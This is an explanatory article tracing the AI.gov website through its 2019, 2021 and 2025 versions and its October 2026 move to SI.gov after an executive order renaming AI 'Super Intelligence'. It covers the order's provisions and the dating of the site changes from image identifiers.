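# The move of the federal AI.gov website to SI.gov in October 2026

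## AI.gov from 2019 to 2025, as archived pages show it

AI.gov was the White House's public website on artificial intelligence. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage. The White House announced the change the same day in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). In October it moved the site's content to SI.gov and rebuilt it under the title *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*.

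AI.gov held three different websites in a little over six years, and for a time before the third it was only a redirect, a server instruction that sends visitors to a different address. An address ending in .gov belongs to an official United States government organization, according to a notice on the websites of the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing, buildings and shared technology for other agencies. The ending doesn't indicate what a site contains, and whoever holds the address can replace the entire website or redirect its visitors.

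The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) was involved in all three. OSTP advises the president on science and technology and coordinates research policy across the agencies. Its director can also hold the rank of assistant to the president. The National Science and Technology Council's *2020–2024 Progress Report* gives both titles for Arati Prabhakar, who ran the office under Joe Biden. Michael Kratsios, who runs it now, had his confirmation hearings in February 2025. He was OSTP's deputy chief technology officer in March 2019, when he presented the first AI.gov at an event in Washington. *White House Provides Info on Federal AI Projects via New Website* (Edwards, 2019) quotes him calling the site "a real hub" for the agencies' AI projects.

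None of the three websites survives at the address, so their contents have to come from stored copies, which are the text of a page as an archive or search index saved it on a given date. Copies were saved at irregular intervals, so a page could appear, change and vanish between two of them. They also tend to omit anything a script draws in the visitor's browser. A copy of SI.gov from 13 October 2026 shows the number of Trump's executive orders on the subject as 0, presumably because an animated counter had not yet run. The dates of copies can also be wrong. A search index dates one copy of the White House's *Administration Actions on AI*, a Biden-era page, to 22 October 2024, but the text describes a national security memorandum that Biden signed on 24 October. The copies don't record who ordered a change or why. That information comes only from press releases, news reports and letters,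 and is missing for some changes.

### The launches of 2019 and 2021

AI.gov predates the Biden administration, which usually gets the credit for it. The mistake is understandable because OSTP announced a "new AI.gov" in May 2021, and the title of FedScoop's *The federal government gets a central AI website in AI.gov* suggests that the government had never had a central AI website before.

The first Trump administration opened a website called AI.gov in March 2019. Federal Times' *How the White House just boosted America's AI focus* (2019) gives the launch date as 19 March. Edwards, writing on 20 March, put the launch on "Tuesday", which was the 19th. The archived page is better evidence of the site's name, since news reports can be imprecise about web addresses. The National Archives preserved the page as it stood when Trump left office in January 2021. In its introduction, the White House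 called it "This AI.gov website" and described it as a portal to the administration's work on AI.

In 2019, AI.gov was probably a short address for a section of whitehouse.gov, with little or no content of its own. Engadget's *White House launches site to highlight AI initiatives* (2019) described it as an offshoot of the White House's site and not a separate government entity. The National Archives keeps it under another name, "Artificial Intelligence for the American People".

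The section had an overview and five parts, one on the executive order of 11 February 2019, "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", and four on AI for American innovation, for American industry, for the American worker, and "with American values". Most of the material was links. According to Route Fifty's *White House launches AI portal* (2019), they led to a summary of a May 2018 White House summit on AI, the research sections of the proposed budget for fiscal year 2020, the committees and agencies with a role in AI, and the agencies' fellowship and training programs. The section also gave examples of AI in use, such as fraud detection in finance and better weather forecasts. Engadget noted that some of the work dated from the Obama administration, including its strategic plan for AI research. A resources page of *Artificial Intelligence for the American People* sorted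 the documents into strategy papers, fact sheets, informational and international material, and speeches, testimony and interviews.

The archived page differs slightly from the one launched in March 2019. Federal Times quoted the launch text as speaking of "four main pillars of emphasis", but the archived version has "several areas of emphasis", followed by the same four names. Someone edited the sentence after the launch. An archive made at the end of an administration shows a website's final version, which may differ from earlier ones.

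After the site launched, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group, objected in *White House Launches AI Website, Questions About Public Input Remain* (2019) that it gave the public no way to comment on AI policy. EPIC had earlier petitioned a White House committee on AI to take public input, with the backing of nearly 100 experts and scientific organizations.

AI.gov launched for the second time on 5 May 2021, which OSTP announced in *The Biden Administration Launches AI.gov* (2021). According to the release, the site would offer policy documents and strategies, examples of AI applications, and news from the agencies and federal advisory boards. Kei Koizumi, then OSTP's acting director, called the site "a more accessible window" into what agencies were doing. It served the National AI Initiative, a government-wide research program that Congress created in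 a law effective 1 January 2021. HealthITAnalytics' *White House Announces Website to Advance Artificial Intelligence* described AI.gov as the initiative's home.

A small unit inside OSTP, the National AI Initiative Office, coordinated the program. FedScoop reported that it had a director, Lynne Parker, and four policy advisers. Parker announced the website on LinkedIn. The newest publication on the site at the time was the final report of the National Security Commission on AI, from two months earlier, on 1 March.

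The White House had announced this office in January 2021, while Trump was still president, and Parker kept her other post, deputy federal chief technology officer, through the change of administration. Both administrations have claimed to have "launched AI.gov". The first Trump White House opened the address, and the Biden White House later put a new site on it for the office it had inherited.

### What the Biden administration published

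At first AI.gov was a policy reference site. The initiative office organized its account of national strategy under six pillars, which The Living Library, an online digest of work on governance, reproduced:

- AI research and development
- research infrastructure
- technical standards and governance for trustworthy AI
- workforce training
- international engagement
- the government's own use of AI, national security included

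The text traced the program to Trump's order of February 2019. In 2021, AI.gov showed more continuity between the two administrations than its later history suggests.

The public list of the government's own AI systems also originated in the Trump years, with a December 2020 executive order that required agencies to inventory their AI uses and share the inventories with each other and the public. Congress later wrote this requirement into law. Agencies began publishing their inventories in June 2022. In a passage that MeriTalk quoted, the initiative office said the inventories should help agencies find similar projects elsewhere in government and reuse the methods, which would save money.

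The White House summarized this for general readers on a short page, *The Government is Using AI to Better Serve the Public* (2023), marked as current on 1 September 2023. It gave five examples of agencies using AI. Patent examiners used it to find earlier inventions similar to the one in an application. The weather agency NOAA used it to analyze urban heat islands, parts of cities that are much hotter than their surroundings. The Social Security Administration used it to identify medical evidence and speed up disability decisions, the Department of Energy to model soil moisture, and the Department of Veterans Affairs to group veterans' written comments by topic.

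On 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office, federal chief information officer Clare Martorana reported in *AI in Action* (2025) that the inventories listed more than 1,700 AI uses at 37 agencies, over twice the figure for 2023. She published the findings on CIO.gov, so part of this record was outside AI.gov from the start.

The site's focus changed after Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), his main action on AI, on 30 October 2023. The order covered the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI, and came with a hiring drive called the National AI Talent Surge. By January 2024, AI.gov was primarily a recruiting site, according to Fortune (2024), which wrote that its text read "like a call to service".

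The White House used its page *Join the National AI Talent Surge* to recruit people to bring AI into government services, build the capacity to regulate it, and strengthen research. The page directed professionals to the federal jobs site USAJOBS, to AI units at the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security, and to the US Digital Service, which lent senior technologists to agencies. It also listed three fellowships for different levels of seniority, all closed to applications when the page was archived. For students, it listed a Defense Department scholarship that paid full tuition and guaranteed a job afterward, and internships at the National Library of Medicine.

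The White House report *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* described ai.gov/apply as the government's "single front door" for such jobs. The administration also published the results on AI.gov, in the *AI Talent Surge Progress Report* (2024). Federal News Network's *White House looks to add 500 AI experts to federal workforce by 2025* (2024) took the main figures from that report. Agencies had hired more than 150 AI experts by late April 2024, and another 94 were due to arrive through the technology fellowships. Applications for AI and AI-related roles between January and March were more than double those in the same months of recent years. These are the administration's counts of its own program, and "AI and AI-enabling roles" is a wide category that includes anyone whose main duties contribute to good AI outcomes.

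"Administration Actions on AI" was the closest thing on the site to a summary of Biden's policy. It contained eight entries:

- the October 2023 executive order
- the national security memorandum of October 2024, with a framework for its use
- the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, five principles for protecting the public from harmful automated systems
- the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, with a supplement on generative AI and a State Department companion on human rights
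- voluntary commitments from companies: seven AI developers at first, then eight more, as well as 28 healthcare providers and payers, and separate pledges to curb AI-made sexual images of real people
- the budget office's rules for agencies' own use of AI
- the national strategic plan for AI research
- a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power and data

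Two of the surviving Biden-era pages end with an invitation headed "Make Your Voice Heard", which asks visitors how AI could work better for them. EPIC had asked for such a channel in 2019. The archived copies don't show whether anyone in government acted on the responses.

### January 2025 and after

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Frazier, 2025, *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*). The hiring page and much of the policy page had been based on that order. The page with the order's text on whitehouse.gov, which passes to each new administration, now returned an error, according to Capacity Media's *Trump revokes Biden AI rules in favour of 'free speech' development*.

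The Biden-era pages on AI.gov also came down, though the exact date is unknown. By June 2025 the address redirected to whitehouse.gov, so the White House must have removed the site before then, presumably at the handover in January. A stored copy of the talent surge page is dated September 2025, but by then AI.gov hosted a new site with quite different content. The copy is therefore more likely a leftover in a search index, or a forgotten file on a server, than a sign that the hiring drive had continued.

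The National Archives' *Archived Presidential White House Websites* lists Trump's 2019 AI site separately, as it does his opioid and coronavirus sites, but its only entry for Biden is the main White House website. That frozen site includes OSTP's release announcing AI.gov because OSTP had posted it on whitehouse.gov. The site's links to AI.gov may not work, and the Biden Library's *Archived Websites* says staff will not repair broken links.

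The rest is most likely in the End of Term Web Archive, a joint project of several institutions that has copied federal websites around each presidential transition since 2008. Its partners copy .gov and .mil sites, especially those that might change or disappear, and AI.gov was such a site in late 2024. The Internet Archive's *Update on the 2024/2025 End of Term Web Archive* (2025) explains that the crawl starts from lists of known government websites and adds nominations from the public. The collection has a full-text index, and a further copy goes to Filecoin, a decentralized storage network. This kind of crawl captures pages and documents well enough but has more trouble with forms and interactive features, and it cannot recover a version that appeared and was removed between two visits.

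### The tool platform that went elsewhere

While AI.gov was empty, another part of the government, GSA, had plans for it. In June 2025, 404 Media's *GitHub is Leaking Trump's Plans to 'Accelerate' AI Across Government* reported on code that GSA had posted publicly. The code was for a website and programming interface called "ai.gov", with a launch date of 4 July. It belonged to GSA's Technology Transformation Services, a unit led by Thomas Shedd, a former Tesla engineer.

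This AI.gov would have had nothing to do with explaining policy to the public. It was a set of tools for federal employees, in three parts:

- a chatbot
- an interface through which agencies could connect their own systems to commercial models, with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the early web page and code under way for services from Amazon and Meta
- an analytics tool called Console, to show how much a given team was using AI

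The page was a draft on a test server. 404 Media checked and found the text nowhere else on the web, so it was unlikely to be generic placeholder text. Techzine reported that the code page went offline after another news site, The Register, asked about it.

On 22 July, after the Fourth of July had passed, members of Congress wrote about the plan to Shedd, GSA's chief information officer and the director of the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body associated with Elon Musk. In the letter, which the Office of Senator Schatz (2025) published, they noted that there were few official details. They asked what AI.gov was for, how the government would choose and pay vendors, how personal data would be protected, and whether the platform would replace any existing website or service. They requested answers by 28 July.

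The White House used the address for something else the next day. GSA released its tools in August 2025 under another name, USAi, at USAi.gov. It had registered that address shortly before, as FedScoop reported in July. GSA offered the platform free to agencies for six months. That trial has ended, and GSA has said it will charge for the service.

USAi is almost certainly the AI.gov platform under a new name, though GSA has not said so. It consists of Chat, Console and API, the same three parts as in the leaked code, and GSA's *Accelerating government AI adoption with USAi* credits Technology Transformation Services among the builders. But that account traces the product to earlier GSA prototypes, including an internal chatbot, and neither it nor GSA's launch announcement mentions AI.gov. The announcement does tie USAi to the White House's AI Action Plan, which was by then on AI.gov. Nobody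 has published a record of who chose between the two uses of the address, or whether there was a dispute. GSA may have needed a new name because the White House wanted AI.gov, or it may have dropped the name first for its own reasons.

### The July 2025 relaunch

The third AI.gov opened on 23 July 2025 to accompany the AI Action Plan, the administration's main policy document on AI, which OSTP released the same day. TheWrap reported the launch under the headline *Trump White House Launches AI Website, Shares Plan for ‘Global Dominance’*.

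GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* described the three pillars of the AI Action Plan. The first, on innovation, calls for removing regulations that slow AI companies, supporting openly available models, and creating test zones where firms can try AI tools quickly. The second, on infrastructure, would speed up environmental permits for data centers, open federal land to them, and expand the electricity grid. The third, on diplomacy and security, calls for exporting complete packages of American hardware, models and software to allies and tightening controls on what rivals can buy.

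The spare front page was headlined "AI Action Plan". Below the headline, the White House said that the United States was in a race for "global dominance" in AI, and argued that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and collect the economic and security benefits. It promised that the nation would win under President Trump, and named the plan's three pillars. The White House repeated this case at slightly greater length on a subpage, *America's AI Action Plan*, where it called the plan the "roadmap to win the race". A list of nine executive orders followed under the heading "How we're advancing AI".

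| Date signed | Executive order listed on AI.gov |
|---|---|
| 23 July 2025 | Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack |
| 23 July 2025 | Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure |
| 23 July 2025 | Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government |
| 23 April 2025 | Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth |
| 15 April 2025 | Restoring Common Sense to Federal Procurement |
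| 23 January 2025 | Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence |
| 20 January 2025 | Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions |
| 3 December 2020 | Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government |
| 11 February 2019 | Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence |

The list jumps from December 2020 to January 2025 and leaves out everything Biden signed, though it includes the rescissions order, which revoked his Executive Order 14110. The two oldest entries are the order that the first AI.gov promoted in 2019 and the one that started the inventories of agency AI uses. Almost nothing else from the earlier sites came back. The front page omits the job listings, the examples of AI at work in agencies, the account of the initiative office and the invitation to comment.

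The text also names no program that a visitor could join or apply to. The closest is the April 2025 order on education, which set up a White House task force and a national student competition that both later had their own pages.

The stored copy lacks the menu, so it does not show which other pages the front page linked to. Its date is a bigger problem. The copy is dated June 2026, but the newest order on its list is from 23 July 2025. Trump signed more orders on AI between those dates, including the one that created the Genesis Mission, a program of AI for science, on 24 November 2025. Either the White House did not update the list for eleven months, or the index gives the wrong date for an older text. Either way, the copy is good evidence for the site as it stood at the relaunch but poor evidence for AI.gov just before the move. An item that is on SI.gov but not in this copy may have been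 new in October 2026, or the White House could have added it to AI.gov at any time in the previous fifteen months.

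## What the September 2026 order requires of federal websites

Executive Order 14434 requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" on their websites where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". It almost certainly does not require them to change a web address, so the White House could have complied by rewriting the text on AI.gov and keeping the address.

The White House posted the order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), at 5:17 p.m. Washington time on 29 September, about four minutes before the fact sheet. Two accounts from the next few days give the most detail on the order's provisions. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, summarizes them for clients. *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency ANI published in the Free Press Journal, quotes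 several passages at length.

### The provisions

The order opens with a statement of purpose that imposes no requirements. In it, Trump argues that today's most advanced systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". He says they amplify human ingenuity and make new things possible in science, medicine and most other fields, so the government's vocabulary should reflect this.

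Under the statement of policy, which comes next, the executive branch "shall use" the new terms in place of the old ones and "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old ones "in any applicable setting". The first requirement is clear, but the second is odd because agencies administer laws that contain the words "artificial intelligence" and answer letters from people who use them. Read strictly, it would prevent an agency from adding "formerly AI" to a web page to help visitors who search for the familiar term. How much it adds to the first requirement depends on what counts as an "applicable setting", and the best guide to that is the order's list of covered materials.

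According to Wiley Rein, the order covers official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory materials, so it plainly applied to AI.gov. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) described SI as the government's "preferred term", which is too weak for the executive branch, where the order is binding. The order has no force outside the executive branch, so Congress, the courts, the states and private companies can keep writing "AI".

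These requirements apply "to the maximum extent permitted by law". An executive order can instruct officials but cannot amend a statute, so agencies must still use any wording that a law fixes. Congress named the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative, the office that coordinates it and the committee that advises on it, so an agency that writes about the committee presumably still has to use its legal name. The phrase seems unlikely to limit the order much for websites, because such phrases are routine in executive orders and few laws dictate what an agency writes on a web page. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) disagrees, taking the phrase as a sign that the order may not reach very far.

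The order also applies only going forward, so existing statutes, regulations, contracts, grants and earlier presidential actions keep their wording. The president or an agency can revise some of these later, but only Congress can revise the statutes. In *AI by any other name*, an analysis for privacy professionals, Dickey also reads the order as not requiring agencies to rewrite historical documents.

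This leaves some doubt about web pages already online on 29 September, since each is both part of a website and something an agency issued earlier. The most natural reading is that agencies should update the running text of a live page but can leave the older documents it links to unchanged. This reading would apply to a site like AI.gov as follows.

| Text on the site | What the order requires |
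|---|---|
| Headings and introductions | The new terms |
| The AI Action Plan of July 2025 | No change, as an earlier document |
| Titles of executive orders from before 29 September 2026 | No change, as earlier presidential actions |
| Names that Congress wrote into law | No change without an act of Congress |
| The address AI.gov | Probably no change |

A site could therefore comply and still use the words "Artificial Intelligence" throughout. Four of the nine executive orders that the White House listed on AI.gov have those words in their titles.

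### New words or a new address

The last row of the table matters most for the move. Neither Wiley Rein nor Dickey reports a provision on web addresses, and the passages ANI quoted don't contain one. A law firm that warns clients about new wording in procurement documents would be unlikely to leave out an instruction to move federal websites.

The order could also be read to cover web addresses. Its list of materials ends with the catch-all "other non-statutory materials", and a web address is a kind of official text. The "AI" in AI.gov is also the abbreviation that the order retires, and the clause about not acknowledging the old terms slightly supports this reading.

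The order applies to new material, and AI.gov had been in use since 2019. Web addresses also differ from the text on a page because other websites, printed documents and bookmarks depend on them staying the same. If the order covered addresses, agencies would have to replace every one that contains "ai" or "artificial-intelligence" and set up redirects. A rule requiring that would probably have included a timetable and instructions, but the only deadline reported in the published summaries is for a proposal to Congress.

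Early practice is consistent with this, though it doesn't prove much. For example, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) last updated its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) on the afternoon after the signing. The new term is in both the title and the last part of the page's address, so NIST seems to have changed both. The page is still on nist.gov, but that domain never had "AI" in it.

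The White House's own pages are slightly better evidence. The menu in a stored copy of the White House fact sheet still has a link to AI.gov and an entry called "Lead the World in AI". The copy must date from after the signing, because the fact sheet did not exist before then, so the White House kept using both the old address and the old term for at least a short while. This suggests that the staff did not think the address had become improper the moment Trump signed, though it may only mean that nobody had updated the menu yet.

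In October the White House moved the content of AI.gov to SI.gov and rebuilt the site. It could instead have put the new wording on AI.gov and left the site where it was, or made SI.gov a second address for the same pages. The most likely explanation is that people in the White House knew what the president wanted and went further than the order required.

They had done so before, when no order required anyone to use the term. *This Was Trump's Big Week to Take Action on AI* (Novak, 2026) describes a television interview from the week before the signing. When the Newsmax anchor Ed Henry used the phrase "AI race", Sebastian Gorka, an adviser to Trump, interrupted to correct him: "As of this week, it's Super Intelligence."

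Trump's own statements have also gone beyond the order. The Stochastic Parrot's *Trump Said He'd Ban the Term 'AI.'* (2026), a machine-run comparison of coverage by 11 news outlets, found that nine quoted the same sentence from a later post, in which he promised that the government would soon be "officially BANNING the term" in "all relevant documents, and everything else". The outlets disagreed about whether this would affect everyone or only the executive branch. A social media post does not amend an executive order, so "everything else" adds no legal duty to change a web address. But the post does show how unwelcome an official site called AI.gov would have been.

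### What counts as Super Intelligence

The order gives SI the same definition that artificial intelligence has in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code. That section is in the *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* chapter, which Congress enacted on 1 January 2021. The definition covers any machine-based system that pursues "human-defined objectives" by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that can influence a real or virtual environment. It also describes these systems as using inputs from machines and people to perceive an environment, turning those perceptions into models through automated analysis, and using the models to produce options for information or action.

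Biden used this definition in Executive Order 14110, and Trump used it in the order that set out his own policy, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The renaming order does not change which systems the definition covers, and Dickey calls the immediate change "linguistic".

The definition sets no minimum level of ability. A small invented example shows how far down it goes.

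Suppose that a clinic run by the Department of Veterans Affairs wants to know how many nurses to schedule. A clerk uses a spreadsheet to fit a formula to two years of records. The formula comes out as 40 visits on an ordinary day, plus 12 if it is a Monday, plus one for each degree Celsius below freezing. For a Monday at five below, it predicts 40 + 12 + 5 = 57 visits. If one nurse can handle 15 visits, the clinic needs four. The spreadsheet meets the statutory definition point by point:

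- It is machine-based, since it runs on a computer.
- The clerk set its objective, which is to predict visits with as little error as possible.
- Its predictions influence a real environment, because they affect how many nurses are on duty.
- It takes inputs from machines, such as temperature readings, and from people, such as the visits that staff enter.
- It "perceives" the clinic through those records. This is the loosest fit, but the statute does not require a camera or any other particular sensor.
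- It turns the records into a model automatically when it fits the formula.
- It uses the model to produce information, the figure of 57, and an option for action, four nurses.

The clinic's spreadsheet, which uses a method from 1805 called least squares, now counts as Super Intelligence on a federal website. A manager's fixed rule to schedule four nurses every Monday would probably fall outside the definition, even if someone typed it into the same spreadsheet, because no automated analysis produced it.

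The old term was already broad. Hammond, in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, calls artificial intelligence an umbrella term that covers chess engines and spam filters as well as language models. Calling a spam filter Super Intelligence is harder to defend than calling it AI, but the order makes Super Intelligence the standard term for the same range of systems, including the roughly 1,700 uses of AI that agencies had reported by January 2025.

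### The choice of the name

Trump settled on the name in September 2026. According to Stanciuc, he proposed "super intelligence" to the United Nations General Assembly the week before the signing and argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. Novak mentions several polls and revisions, so this was presumably the last round.

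The result shows which of two names Trump's followers preferred, but not whether they wanted a new name, since keeping the old one was not an option. Stanciuc points out that the order cites no other consultation.

Trump also posted two pages signed by him and six technology executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Stanciuc presents these pages as part of the order, but Compton reports that the executives signed a separate accord. Compton's account is more plausible because an executive order needs only the president's signature. Either way, the executives' signatures do not affect what a federal website must call the technology.

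Trump has renamed other things, including the Gulf of Mexico and Lake Ontario, but the closest precedent is the Department of Defense. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes "Department of War" as a secondary designation that the department uses under a September 2025 order. Under both that order and the 2026 one, the old name remains in law because only Congress can change it. But the 2025 order added a name for use alongside the old one, while the 2026 order requires agencies to stop using the old term wherever the law allows.

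### The dispute over the meaning

The White House argues that the term "artificial intelligence" no longer fits the technology. The computer scientist John McCarthy used the term in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth College. According to Stanciuc's summary of the fact sheet, the White House objects that it implies tools that merely copy human thinking. The argument has some merit. Hammond notes that the leading chatbots struggled with basic arithmetic in early 2023, and that current models make major mathematical discoveries in an afternoon.

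The new name conflicts with the ordinary technical meaning of "superintelligence", an intellect that exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Jason Blazakis raises this objection in Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), arguing that by using the word, Trump has entered a dispute between people who expect such machines to bring prosperity and people who fear that they could wipe out humanity.

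His account of the term is the standard one. The reference publisher EBSCO defines superintelligence as a theoretical form of AI far beyond the most intelligent humans. The definition still holds, though EBSCO's description of current systems as good only at specific tasks is out of date. Policy analysts were using the word in this sense just before Trump signed the order. On 21 September, Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarized a paper from RAND, a research organization that advises the US government, on how the country could keep its advantage on an "uncertain path to superintelligence". RAND treated superintelligence as something the United States had yet to reach. The order, signed eight days later, made "Super Intelligence" the official term for software that the government had used for years.

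The space and the capitals do little to distinguish the two meanings, because they are inaudible in speech and people drop them in writing. The order's term already appears as "superintelligence" in the summary above Dickey's article, which came out the day after the signing.

Even a sympathetic organization has not adopted the order's meaning. When the Foundation for American Innovation, a policy institute, renamed its AI program in November, Hammond reserved "Super Intelligence" for persistent, goal-directed agents that "exceed human experts along multiple dimensions". That is close to the systems Trump describes in the order's opening passage but far from the order's definition. The strongest objection to the new name is that the White House justifies it with the most advanced systems but applies it to all AI systems. A visitor who reads on a federal page that an agency "uses SI" cannot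 tell whether that means a frontier model or the clinic's spreadsheet.

### The proposal to Congress

The order required Michael Kratsios, the assistant to the president for science and technology, to submit proposed legislative language within 60 days, consulting the heads of other agencies as needed. According to Dickey, the proposal must address a federal definition of "super intelligence", possible changes to references to AI in existing statutes, and any further executive action that may be appropriate. Wiley Rein expects the changes to affect the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, the CHIPS and Science Act, and the laws that authorize AI research and standards work at several agencies.

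The firm also suggests that the proposal will be based on a speech Kratsios gave to the UN Security Council on 23 September. The speech seems unlikely to be the basis for the definition itself. As the firm describes it, the speech covered economic opportunity, model testing, cybersecurity and the case against new international bodies, none of which helps decide which systems count as SI.

Kratsios could write the definition in two obvious ways. He could keep the existing one and replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the statutes. That would be simple, but the clinic's spreadsheet would then be Super Intelligence in law as well as on websites. Or he could propose a narrower definition that covers only the most capable systems, which would address the main objection to the name. The government would then need another term for less capable systems, because the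 order has retired "artificial intelligence."

The 60 days ended on 28 November 2026. It is unclear whether Kratsios delivered a proposal by then. The order reportedly requires him to submit the language but not to publish it, so a draft could exist that the public has not seen. Only Congress can put a new definition into the statute, and until it does, the 2021 definition applies to both terms.

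## How and when the address changed

The White House almost certainly put the rebuilt site on SI.gov on 12 or 13 October 2026, two weeks after Trump signed the renaming order. It had probably changed the wording on AI.gov earlier, on or around 6 October. Both dates are inferences from technical traces in the pages, because no public statement seems to give them.

Michael Kratsios, who had presented the first AI.gov in 2019, was the obvious person to announce the new site, but no text of such an announcement has been found, either from him or second-hand in the trade press. On 4 December, OSTP's news page on the White House website listed five items from October: an agreement with Finland, the national science medals, a fact sheet on science initiatives, an international statement on science, and a speech by Kratsios at a science summit on 9 October. None has SI.gov in its title. Kratsios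 may have mentioned the site in the speech or announced it on social media, but any reasons he gave for changing the address as well as the term are unknown.

### Dates in the image files

The code of the White House fact sheet on the renaming order includes its publication time, to the second. The front pages of AI.gov and SI.gov don't include theirs, but they load their images from Webflow, a commercial service for building websites. Webflow gives each project (the working version of one website) and each image a 24-character identifier, and both are visible in the image's address. The first eight characters of each appear to be the time when Webflow created the item, in seconds since the start of 1970, written in hexadecimal (base 16).

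The identifier of the SI.gov project begins with 6accf825. The conversion takes three steps:

1. In hexadecimal the letters a to f stand for 10 to 15, and each place is worth 16 times the one to its right. So 6accf825 is 6×16⁷ + 10×16⁶ + 12×16⁵ + 12×16⁴ + 15×16³ + 8×16² + 2×16 + 5, or 1,791,817,765 seconds.
2. A day has 86,400 seconds, which makes 20,738 whole days with 54,565 seconds left over.
3. Counting 20,738 days from 1 January 1970 gives 12 October 2026. The remaining seconds give 15:09:25 UTC, or 11:09 a.m. in Washington.

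The layout matches the standard identifier in the database program MongoDB, which consists of a time, a random part and a counter. It is fairly safe to infer that Webflow uses the same layout, because the stored copies of the two front pages contain eight different values, all of which fall between July 2025 and October 2026. Eight characters can express any moment between 1970 and 2106, so an arbitrary value would have less than a 1% chance of falling in that period.

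The identifiers also fit the AI.gov relaunch on 23 July 2025. According to them, someone created the project two weeks earlier, added the presidential seal a week after that, and uploaded the photograph of Trump on launch day.

This also shows the main limit of the method. An identifier shows when a project was created or a file was uploaded, but a web team can work on a site for weeks before publishing it. The identifiers therefore give the earliest possible date for a version of a page that contains the file, and the copies give the latest possible date if their own dates are right.

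| Date and time (UTC) | Trace |
|---|---|
| 9 July 2025, 20:11 | Webflow project for AI.gov |
| 16 July 2025, 21:56 | Presidential seal on AI.gov |
| 23 July 2025, 21:54 | Photograph of Trump on AI.gov |
| 11 December 2025, 16:27 | New preview image for links to AI.gov on social media |
| 29 September 2026, 21:21 | Fact sheet on the renaming order |
| 6 October 2026, 18:11 | Two "SI GOV" logos on AI.gov |
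| 12 October 2026, 15:09 | Webflow project for SI.gov |
| 12 October 2026, 15:51 | Preview image for links to SI.gov |
| 13 October 2026 | Stored copies of both front pages |

The December 2025 preview image shows that the White House edited AI.gov at least once between the relaunch and the renaming, but it doesn't show whether anyone also updated the list of executive orders.

### New words, then a new site

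The dates suggest that the White House put the new term on the existing site before changing the address. The copy of AI.gov dated 13 October is titled *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan*, and its two logos, one white and one navy, read "SI GOV". Both logos were uploaded in the same second on 6 October, a week after the signing.

The text may have changed before the logos did, since text edits leave no identifier. The new page was clearly an edit of the old one. For instance, a button relabeled "Read the Executive Order" still linked to ai.gov/action-plan.

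The logos are also the earliest sign of the new address. A team changing only the terminology would have had little reason to put "SI GOV" at the top of a site called AI.gov, so the White House had probably chosen the name SI.gov by 6 October and may already have held the domain. SI.gov may even have briefly shown the edited AI.gov pages, because one Webflow project can serve more than one address.

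The second step came on 12 October, the Columbus Day federal holiday, when someone created a separate SI.gov project. They probably duplicated an existing project, which would have made Webflow give new identifiers to several hundred items at once. The project and its logo have the same creation time to the second, and nobody could open a new project and upload a logo by hand that quickly. The counters at the end of their identifiers are also 586 apart, which fits a bulk copy.

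The original was probably the AI.gov project, or a redesign that began as a copy of it, because the logo file has the same name on both sites. If so, the duplicate was made on 12 October, and the design work could have started earlier. A preview image made for SI.gov followed 42 minutes later, so the version in the stored copy can't have been online before then.

Both front pages also contain the same verification code, which Google issues to an account holder to prove control of a website. An outsider could copy the code from the public page but could not place it on a .gov site, so presumably the same team runs both sites, or one team gave the other access to its project. The code does not identify the team, which could be White House staff, another agency or a contractor.

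### Redirects and old links

AI.gov apparently did not redirect to SI.gov right away. Each address returned its own page in a copy dated 13 October. The images only partly confirm those dates. The White House page at SI.gov can't be older than the afternoon of 12 October, but the one at AI.gov could be as old as 6 October. If the index misdated the AI.gov copy by a few days, the White House could have started a redirect as soon as SI.gov opened.

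There is no clear evidence of a redirect since then, either. On 4 December the main menu of the White House website still had an entry called "AI.Gov", while the footer of the same page listed "SI.gov". The White House had already changed another menu entry from "Lead the World in AI" to "Lead the World in SI". The "AI.Gov" entry could lead to the old site or to a redirect, or it could already link to the new site under an outdated label. The White House certainly opened a new site for this material, but there is no proof that it closed the old one.

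A redirect would not be unusual for AI.gov. The address forwarded to whitehouse.gov when it opened in 2019, according to FedScoop's *The White House now has a special webpage for its AI efforts*, and did so again in June 2025.

Whether old links would still lead to the right pages depends on how the White House sets up a redirect. The simplest kind sends every visitor to the new front page, whatever page they asked for. A more careful one changes only the name of the site, so a link to ai.gov/initiatives/education leads to si.gov/initiatives/education. This would work for the education page and the page on the Presidential Challenge, a student competition, because each has the same path on both sites.

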